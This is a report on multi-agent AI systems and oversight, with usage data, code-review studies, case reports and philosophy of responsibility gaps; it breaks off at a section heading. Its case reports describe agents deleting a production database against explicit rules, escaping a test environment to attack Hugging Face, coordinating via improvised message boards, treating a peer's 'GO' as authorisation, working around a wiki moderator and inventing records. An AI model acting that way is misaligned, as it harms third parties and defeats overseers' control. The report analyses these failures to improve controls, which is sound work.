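The prevalence of multi-agent systems depends heavily on the industry. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. They found that firms had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. When a customer-service system had several agents, one typically passed the whole case to a specialist agent and stopped, so often only one was active at a time. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for these consultations, which is enough to describe a pattern but too few to estimate how common it is.

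They name coding as the exception. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent gave work to at least one sub-agent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Because the product starts the sub-agents itself, programmers may be running multi-agent systems without having set out to build them.

One person may also run several agents side by side. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users had at least three working at once at some point in a week. Buteau's *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* cites OpenAI figures showing that about two thirds of outside users ran no sessions at the same time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's own staff. But Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that more than 60% of users run several tasks at once at some point in the day. The figures may count tasks and sessions differently or cover different users, and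 they leave the true share somewhere between a third and well over half.

Parallel agents compete for one person's attention even when they cannot affect each other and so are not a multi-agent system. The most active 1% of OpenAI staff each had agents running for a combined 71 hours or more in a single day, an average of about three agents around the clock. Nobody can watch and interrupt agents on that scale, so the supervision that Anthropic describes becomes harder to sustain as people add agents.

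Agents seem to connect to other companies' agents less often than to tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, while six supported Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents. Support for a standard makes these connections possible but doesn't show how often customers use them.

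### Limits that firms build in

Many firms keep control by restricting what their agents may do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or in pilots and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance. Some teams let agents read a system but not change it, or had them propose actions for an engineer to carry out.

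A coding agent that averages ten actions per prompt, and sometimes takes over 100, is therefore much less restricted than most of these systems. Part of the difference comes from sampling. Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences, an online course and professional networks, and excluded agents that never reached a pilot. Their data are also over a year old.

The results fit the rival view well, since these teams keep control through design. They also give some support to the claim about growth, because teams told interviewers that they accept less capable agents to keep them reliable. They would have little reason to do this if longer and freer runs were just as easy to control.

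Some agent products lack controls that a firm would need. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 20 of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms offered only a single switch for all agents. Twelve products either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. The researchers relied on public information, and only four companies sent substantive corrections, so some products may have undocumented controls.

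Customers can also switch off many of the existing controls. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines what vendors of coding agents say about 15 mechanisms that can require a person's involvement or block an action. According to the vendors' descriptions, 13 of these are optional or can be bypassed. For instance, if a project's rule about who may write code blocks GitHub's agent, GitHub suggests exempting the agent. The documents contain no data on how many customers do this.

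### Human involvement in complex work

Anthropic's February study includes a comparison that comes close to testing whether supervision weakens as work grows. The company examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems had made through its API. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across all tasks, 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible.

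The difference does not show that complexity caused people to lose control. Approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and experienced users, who approve less anyway, may take on more of the complex work. A model classified whether a person was involved, and it sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was. Anthropic also could not group the calls into sessions, so it could not count how many agents each system had.

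Better logs would allow accurate counts, but they would not show what effect the number of agents or the strictness of the controls has, because firms choose the two together. A bank may limit an agent to five steps because its mistakes are expensive. That agent could then have a worse record than an unrestricted one that sorts photos, even if the limit prevents most errors.

Records of use are good evidence of habits, how common a practice is and how it changes. These datasets cannot show whether adding agents weakens control, because none comes from a firm that added agents in randomly chosen offices and changed nothing else.

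### Who reviews agents' code

Public software projects keep a more open record. A programmer or an agent submits a change as a pull request, and others can comment before somebody merges it into the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and a person had visibly taken part in only 15.9%.

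In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall rate of human review for agents' pull requests therefore reflects which projects agents contribute to more than how projects treat agents' work. Maintainers can also read a change without commenting, so the true rates may be higher for both.

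People's role in these reviews differed more. Instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, made up 26% of human comments on agents' changes and 1.6% of those on changes by human authors. Of the changes that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 8% of those by agents and 25% of those by human authors. An auditor who counted only whether a person had taken part would miss this shift from judging the code to directing the agent.

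The person or agent who submits a change often also accepts it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) finds that, among merged pull requests, the submitter did the merging for 77.5% of those by agents and 57.6% of those by humans. Such self-merging weakens the separation between authorship and approval, though it was already common before agents were used.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Review by agents alone therefore does not seem to lead to automatic approval. The agents may have been stricter than people, or maintainers may have spent their time reviewing changes they already wanted.

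In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and 77.8% said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The researchers collected nearly 3,900 email addresses and also advertised online. Few of those invited replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The answers are still consistent with the model in which agents produce decisions faster than people can verify them.

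Respondents were more willing to review an AI-written change if an identifiable person would remain responsible for the code after the merge. They did not reject AI-written changes on principle. Some projects have a similar rule. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, which found that 118 had a policy on AI and that 74% of those policies required human involvement.

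### Who answers for agents inside firms

There is much less evidence on ownership inside firms, and much of it comes from companies that sell a remedy. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) collects several such surveys. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, asked 300 business leaders whether they could prove that an agent had caused an incident, and 26% were very confident that they could. The other 74% may include many who were fairly confident, and no respondent had to demonstrate it.

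Stojan also cites a note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that combines vendor-sponsored surveys. According to the note, 43% of organisations use shared accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under a person's identity, and 68% cannot reliably tell agents from people in their logs. The Alliance describes the note as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. If the figures are even roughly right, many firms have not yet given each agent its own login, which is a fairly simple step. The figures concern whether a firm could find the responsible person, but not whom it has named.

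Experts mostly agree that the responsible party must be human. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consultancy BCG asked a panel whether "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail", and 21 of the 29 who responded agreed. These are informed opinions about how firms should assign responsibility, and they include no data on how firms actually assign it.

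Interviews give a better idea of what it is like to be the person named. SmarterArticles describes a study in which Christine Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI to support decisions. Some kept the final say and used the system as an assistant. Others had to explain decisions that the system had in effect already made, such as the refusal of a loan. One finance worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." To fully explain or change the decisions they answered for, these workers needed reasons they could pass on and a way to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.

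The retailer's clerk would be in this position if the policy agent refused a refund and she had to defend the refusal without being able to reverse it. The researchers chose the 16 workers to illustrate contrasting cases, so the interviews do not show how common her position is. The researchers also did not compare single systems with teams of agents. Evidently, even one system can leave staff answering for decisions they have no power over, when a firm moves those decisions to software.

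## Case reports of failures and of control that held

Case reports can show how a particular failure unfolded, which usage logs seldom do, and can reveal gaps that nobody had thought to measure. The same four questions apply to each case: what authority the agent had and who granted it, which check should have caught the problem, whether anyone could undo the action, and who answered for it.

### A contact list that never existed

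The AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat that visitors can join. In spring 2025 the agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to recover. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents' own addresses and the help desk's.

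The agents acted within their authority, since the organisers had given them wide freedom to send emails and open accounts. The failure was in a check on completed work. Sonnet's search for the list should have settled the matter, but it produced a file that could be mistaken for a damaged original.

The agents also wrote their own long-term notes, which helps to explain why the mistake lasted. They later recorded that they had also lost responses to a sign-up form. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reproduces a message in which an organiser told them that one agent had probably invented this and that all of them had then saved it to memory. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent can compare a claim with the log of its actions within a session, but after several rounds of summarising only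 the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as fact.

The organisers could still change what the agents did. When they told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, o3 chose one immediately. Correcting a false record took much longer, perhaps because the corrections came partly from visitors or because each agent had its own copy of the error. The damage was small. The agents ran for about two hours a day, the event took place with 23 guests, and AI Digest published the mistakes itself. These models are now old, and newer ones may make things up less.

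### A deleted production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

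Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so its authority to do so was implicit. Crane says that Railway did not warn him how much the token could do and offered no way to limit it. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, disputes the second point. Customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, though Abdelwahab concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the loss. But these limits restrict only where a token works, so a token created to manage the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's data.

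Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Such rules are only text that the model reads, so they cannot block a command. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent's account may be right, but a model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what caused that action.

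A delay at Railway would have been a stronger check. Customers who deleted a volume through the website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer had deleted a volume with such a command. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that these deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. At least some of Railway's staff therefore knew about the difference before the PocketOS loss.

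According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, but it later restored all the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as hardware failure. The deletion was reversible only because of these copies, which PocketOS did not control and apparently did not know about.

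Railway explained what had happened and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software. When the data was restored, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. The rental firms, which had chosen neither the agent nor the host, did emergency work by hand that weekend.

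### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had authorised them to attack practice targets inside it. OpenAI had left off safeguards that its public products have because it wanted to measure the most the models could do, as it explained in its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026).

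OpenAI had also intended most of the agents to work alone, but they left notes for one another in an internal service they could all reach. They used it as an improvised message board to share discoveries and divide up work. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Business Today (2026).

One exchange resembles the experiments on requests that claim authority. An agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems without authorisation, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then treated the message as authorisation in its reasoning and carried on, although the second agent had no authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

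Several checks could have caught the problem. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had made a new board.

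OpenAI's software for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the monitors it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied the incident by then, so the estimate may overstate how well its July monitors would have done. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the activity on its systems. They disclosed it on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to the agents.

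The design of the test made things worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents had little reason to stop and report that a task seemed impossible. In later tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This strongly supports the view that design matters more than the number of parts, though the evidence comes from the company whose design was at fault.

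Some agents had placed private evaluation data in a public dataset. Companies can replace stolen credentials and rebuild machines, but they cannot recall information that others may have copied. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", published a technical report and worked with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published their own findings. It also delayed training and clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

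### Thousands of edits to a German wiki

An earlier episode came to light only later. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that in May 2026 thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki for programmers, which they had permission to read but not to change. According to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the agents were using the wiki to collaborate on a web research test.

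OpenAI's restriction should have limited the agents to reading. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the remaining check was its human moderator. Business Today reports that the moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks. According to Fortune (2026), one agent responded to the deletions by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page. The edits could be undone, but an outsider did the work, and the agents could add pages much faster than one person could remove them.

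About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is a clue but not proof, because anyone can register such a name. Fortune also reports that the activity stopped abruptly after the site had visitors from addresses tied to OpenAI, which suggests that the company could stop the agents once it looked. The public learned of the episode from outside researchers, who told Reuters they had found it in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in the report on the Hugging Face incident. It also disputed that the activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

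### Anthropic's open test environment

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's live systems. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the incidents involved six runs and that the instructions had described a simulated environment with no internet access.

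*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models had permission to attack simulated targets, but they attacked real ones. A simple check was missing: trying to reach an outside website from the test environment before the first run. Closing the connection would prevent further access but not reverse what had happened. Anthropic disclosed the incidents, but because the mistake arose between two firms, it is harder for an outsider to tell which one was responsible for the check.

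### The European Commission's response

Both companies published explanations, but a regulator may also be able to penalise them. In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It has held its enforcement powers since 2 August, shortly after the incidents.

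Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the breaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, and the breaches happened during tests, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Act does not apply, any consequences will have to come from other laws or from the companies themselves, even though it is known which companies ran the agents.

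### An operator who kept the final decisions

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a person who kept control of work she could not have done herself. She ran a software platform that handled tasks such as scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. She had no formal training in software engineering, so agents wrote the code and did much of the technical review. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her answers with six months of project records.

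At the start of each session, the coding agent read a rulebook that included lessons from earlier work. The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. After the agent wrote the code, the change went through automatic tests and then to a second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation. The operator tried the result in a private staging copy, and nothing entered production without her approval. File permissions and the system's architecture prevented the agents from accessing production data. For difficult decisions, she separately asked models from several companies the same question and compared their answers.

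Agents could also propose new lessons for the rulebook, but only those the operator approved became permanent. In the AI Village, by contrast, each agent could write something it had made up straight into its own memory. Ferris and Bonilla call the operator's arrangement asymmetric delegation, because she handed over nearly all the work but kept the decisions that would last or affect the live system.

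Her automated supervisors were unreliable. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so it would show 100% if 20 of 100 checks stopped reporting and the other 80 passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

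These examples mostly concern monitors and audits, and Ferris and Bonilla do not report how often the reviewing agents missed faulty code. The reviewers came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may well have overlooked the same kinds of errors. The disruption also shows that the operator's control was incomplete, since she had to approve every change to the software but the monitor could act on its own verdict without her approval.

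In response, when she confirmed a fault, she had an agent fix it and look for similar ones, and the checks were tested against a deliberate copy of the failure to see whether they would catch it. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. A later comparison with four outside sources of security guidance found that her checks already covered 69 of 84 items (82%). That is respectable for someone without training, but it measures which topics the checks address, not whether the platform is secure. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show that her method led to fewer defects.

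The operator was accountable for what entered production because she had approved it. She could judge a page or a payroll screen by trying it, but she could learn a backup's condition only from the software that was supposed to check it. Adding a reviewer therefore gave her the new job of working out what the reviewer had actually checked.

### Agents in software delivery pipelines

A similar division of authority appears across much of the software industry. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) reviewed research prototypes and commercial products that use agents in delivery pipelines, the automated processes that build, test and release programs. They distinguished two kinds of authority. Data-plane authority lets an agent do limited work within a run, such as writing a patch or repeating a test. Control-plane authority lets it change the pipeline itself, including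 the rules for who must approve a release and when the system should return to an earlier version.

None of the systems examined let agents use control-plane authority without human approval. Agents usually proposed a change, and a person decided whether to merge it. The reviewer can easily reject a bad proposal at that stage, and whoever merges one can be identified and asked why. Safety depended on these approvals and permissions because none of the systems had built-in guarantees about what the agent would do.

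The review is better evidence of how companies design their products than of how well the controls work. Barnes and colleagues chose representative examples and relied partly on vendors' documents, which may be incomplete or promotional. They found little public evidence on outcomes. Formal approval may also mean little in practice, because few agent-written changes on GitHub show signs of human review and customers can switch off many vendor controls.

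Barnes and colleagues worry most about gradual expansion of an agent's authority. A firm might first let an agent write patches, then edit the pipeline's instructions, then adjust the threshold for a release. Each step can look sensible, but together they give the agent control of releases without anyone deciding to. Jarmak suggests widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and keeping some approvals permanently. An agent with a good record of fixing tests would then not be allowed to change the rules for releases on the strength of that record.

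### Which failures needed several agents

Reid and colleagues distinguish between failures that arise from interaction between agents and those that a single agent can produce. One way to apply this distinction is to imagine each case with only one agent.

| Case | With only one agent | What other agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Invented contact list | It could have recorded its own invention | Three more agents searched and repeated the claim |
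| Deleted database | The same loss | Nothing |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | An escape was possible | Shared discoveries, divided work and a false authorisation |
| German wiki | Some unauthorised edits | Most of the volume, and a reason to post |
| Anthropic's tests | The same access, as far as is known | Nothing reported |
| Faulty automatic repair | The same disruption | Nothing |

The database deletion required only one agent with one excessive permission, and a badly written script with the same token could also have caused it. Adding agents would increase the risk of such a failure mainly because more of them could find the token.

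Interaction between agents made a difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's timeline shows one agent reaching the internet in May, so an agent could escape without a group. But agents could build on one another's discoveries, and one agent stopped hesitating when another posted a single word. OpenAI thinks that working together gave the agents abilities well beyond those of any single agent.

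OpenAI had not intended to build that group. Its design kept most of the agents apart, with almost no approved channels between them, but they became a multi-agent system because they could all write to the same place. A firm that runs a thousand separate agents with a shared folder may also have built a multi-agent system without intending to.

### Why the cases are not a fair sample

Failures become public when they are dramatic, when outsiders notice, or when someone has a reason to write about them. Crane's post drew wide attention, while the earlier deletion at Railway was recorded in little more than a forum thread. The wiki episode might have stayed unknown if researchers had not looked for it. Swarms of agents also attract more coverage than badly chosen permissions, so multi-agent failures may be over-represented.

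Reports of failures also leave out firms that have the same weakness but have had no incident. Suppose nine in ten reported deletions involve a token with too much access. If nine in ten of all firms that use agents also have such tokens, the reports give no evidence that the tokens raise the risk. The case for narrower tokens therefore rests on how the deletion happened rather than on how often similar cases are reported.

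Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes the total number of runs. It found serious failures in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not a rate for ordinary use, because the runs were security tests and the figure counts only the failures the search found. It shows that a serious failure can be very rare per run and still happen several times when a company runs enough tests.

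Success stories have the opposite bias. A person whose method failed badly would be less likely to become a case study in control, and the operator in the healthcare case helped to create the workflow she described. Ferris and Bonilla reduced this problem by checking records and concentrating on failures. No such remedy exists for a control that nothing has yet challenged, because a release gate that has never received a dangerous change looks as successful on paper as one that has stopped fifty.

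The parties' accounts also serve their interests. Crane emphasises what his suppliers did wrong, Railway emphasises safeguards it already had, and OpenAI calls the incident it describes a warning to the whole industry. The accounts are most credible where they agree, or where a company admits something embarrassing, as OpenAI did about the warning in May.

### Where control points belong

The clearest lesson is that a control on a hard-to-reverse action has to cover every route to that action, as well as sit outside the model. Railway had a good safeguard on its website, where people deleted things, but none on the route that software used. The retailer in the refund example would make the same mistake if it held large refunds that clerks entered on screen but not those that an agent sent straight to the payment system.

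Backups also have to be kept where the agent can't delete them. Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery separate from whatever could destroy the original. PocketOS recovered its data from a copy that the agent's token could not delete. A firm can easily test this by checking whether the agent's credentials also allow it to delete the backups.

Shared memory needs its own control when agents rely on it later. The 93-person list had no source, so a rule requiring agents to link each claim to its source would have made the list easier to challenge. A person does not need to approve every note, but the healthcare operator's approval step is safer for consequential entries, such as a standing instruction or a claim that someone has authorised an action.

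Stopping and restarting are separate decisions. People at OpenAI interrupted the agents' activity in early July, but those who let testing resume did not know what colleagues had seen in May. Whoever approves a restart needs the earlier warnings as well as the authority to refuse. The speed of a failure also affects which controls can help. A rule that gives staff 30 minutes to respond can limit an intrusion that develops over several days, but only a restriction or delay already in place could have helped against a deletion that took nine seconds.

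Automatic checks can react fast enough, but the healthcare case shows the danger of letting them do too much. A monitor that can only pause work usually does less damage when it is wrong than one that can also restart, repair or delete. The difference is smaller where pausing is itself harmful, for example in a hospital's live systems, so the firm has to decide what the monitor may do for each kind of action.

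Jarmak argues for assigning responsibility only to those who have control. When several organisations are involved, this can exclude the person who notices the problem. The wiki's moderator could delete pages but could not stop the agents that wrote them, and the agents' account names did not reliably show who could. A verified identity with a working contact for the operator would have let the moderator report the problem on 2 June to someone who could stop it.

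## Philosophical and legal arguments about who answers

An investigation can establish what each agent did without settling who should answer for the result. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible when there are many contributors or the machine is unpredictable. Courts still have to decide, and they have several ways to hold someone liable without first identifying the decisive error.

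### Many hands

The difficulty of deciding who is responsible is older than AI agents. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, finds the two usual ways of assigning responsibility inadequate: holding the person at the top responsible for everything, and holding the organisation responsible as a whole. Leaders who "take responsibility" often suffer few consequences, and their doing so tends to end the search for others who were responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats its members alike, however much each contributed.

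Thompson argues that people are still responsible for outcomes they help to cause unless they act in ignorance or under compulsion, and that these excuses cover less than officials like to think. In an oil spill, for example, particular people skipped the safety precautions, even if no individual caused all the environmental damage. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, because competent managers expect certain kinds of mistakes and guard against them. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, also rejects the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway.

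In the refund example, nobody chose to overpay the customer by $810, but the person who approved a handoff form with no field for the item's price should have expected agents to sometimes pass on incomplete notes.

Thompson accepts that the harm can still exceed what individuals can fairly be blamed for. He therefore proposes naming overseers who monitor how the organisation works and answer for defects they fail to correct. The overseers need to know who did what so that they can redesign the right jobs. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 because its 567-page report described agencies' failure to share information but did not identify the people who failed to share it.

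He admits that his remedy means "creating more hands", but with more precise duties. Although the problem comes from having many contributors, adding one with a clear job can reduce it. This favours the rival view that design and ownership matter more than the number of contributors.

### The responsibility gap

A different problem can arise with one machine and one owner. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could know about and control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

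A machine that learns during use does not fit this arrangement, because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory and no manual can describe it fully. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the system correctly and the operator gave no wrong command, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

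Much depends on what a person must be able to predict. Matthias dismisses statistical prediction because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error by any particular lift. But people rarely need such a guarantee before they can answer for a risk. A retailer that expects one refund in 1,000 to be wrong cannot predict which one, yet it can cap payments, set money aside or decide against using the agent. Because it can control the risk in these ways, it can fairly answer for the decision to take it, even though it does not control each action. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a system without adequate warnings.

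The internal settings of most current language models stay fixed during use, so these models do not keep learning in Matthias's sense. Their behaviour still varies with the notes, documents and messages they receive. Adding agents adds messages, which makes each agent's actions harder to predict, although the gap Matthias describes can arise with a single agent.

### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that "responsibility" refers to at least four things, and that AI can undermine each in a different way. The examples in the table adapt their definitions to the refund system.

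| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Three teams each take reasonable care, and the wrong refund still goes out |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The clerk cannot tell a customer why the policy agent refused her refund |
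| Public accountability | Public officials explain their decisions to a public forum | A tax office uses the same software, and the contractor will not disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | People recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | The engineers who design the handoff form think only about speed |

Only some causes of the culpability gap are new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car whose driver shares control with an automated system. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems and a third supplies the machine learning, which uses data from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. After a crash, each party may have a legitimate excuse. A bureaucracy can produce the same result without any AI, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat the problem of many hands as an older source of the gap, which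 AI makes worse because it is hard to explain.

Of the philosophical arguments, this one is the most relevant to adding agents and tools. Each new supplier can bring another excuse, even if none of the components learns. The same applies to public bodies that exchange data. A citizen whose record is wrong may struggle to find out which body to approach, because several small contributions can add up to the error.

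Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules alone can close the gap. A rule that makes the retailer compensate a customer does not help the clerk explain the refusal, and the engineers may still think only about speed.

### Replies that the gap is absent or harmless

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that they do much harm. He defines a gap as a case where a system's autonomy means that nobody can justly be blamed for what it did. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify its risks. She cannot predict what it will do, but if it injures someone, she is to blame because she was negligent. The same goes for anyone who is reckless or malicious, so gaps can arise only where people took due care.

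If that is right, gaps do not remove people's reasons to be careful, because those who are careless can still face blame, claims for damages and punishment. Königs adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even when it would be unfair to blame them.

The reply works less well for systems with many contributors. Königs's engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, and Königs sets aside the problem of many hands, though he expects some of his findings to carry over to it. In the retailer's system, three teams can each take due care over their own agent while nobody has the job of checking that the agents work together. The retailer's management arguably should have given somebody that job. It is less obvious who should have assigned it where the work spans the retailer and the supplier.

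It is also unclear what due care requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this point against a similar argument that compares AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but whether anyone can set them for AI is disputed.

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is flexible enough to take in new technologies. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe Tigard's alternative as forward-looking, corrective responsibility. On such a view, a retailer that repairs the handoff form and retests its agents is exercising responsibility even if nobody deserves blame. This view suits agents that somebody maintains, but it offers little help when nobody can identify an agent's owner, because there is no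 one to make the correction.

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and handing the choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. Few business decisions are tragic in this sense, and the argument would not excuse a retailer for a wrong refund.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, argues against Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words, since Königs says that if a gap had to be a problem by definition, he would conclude that gaps do not exist. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

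### Too many people to answer

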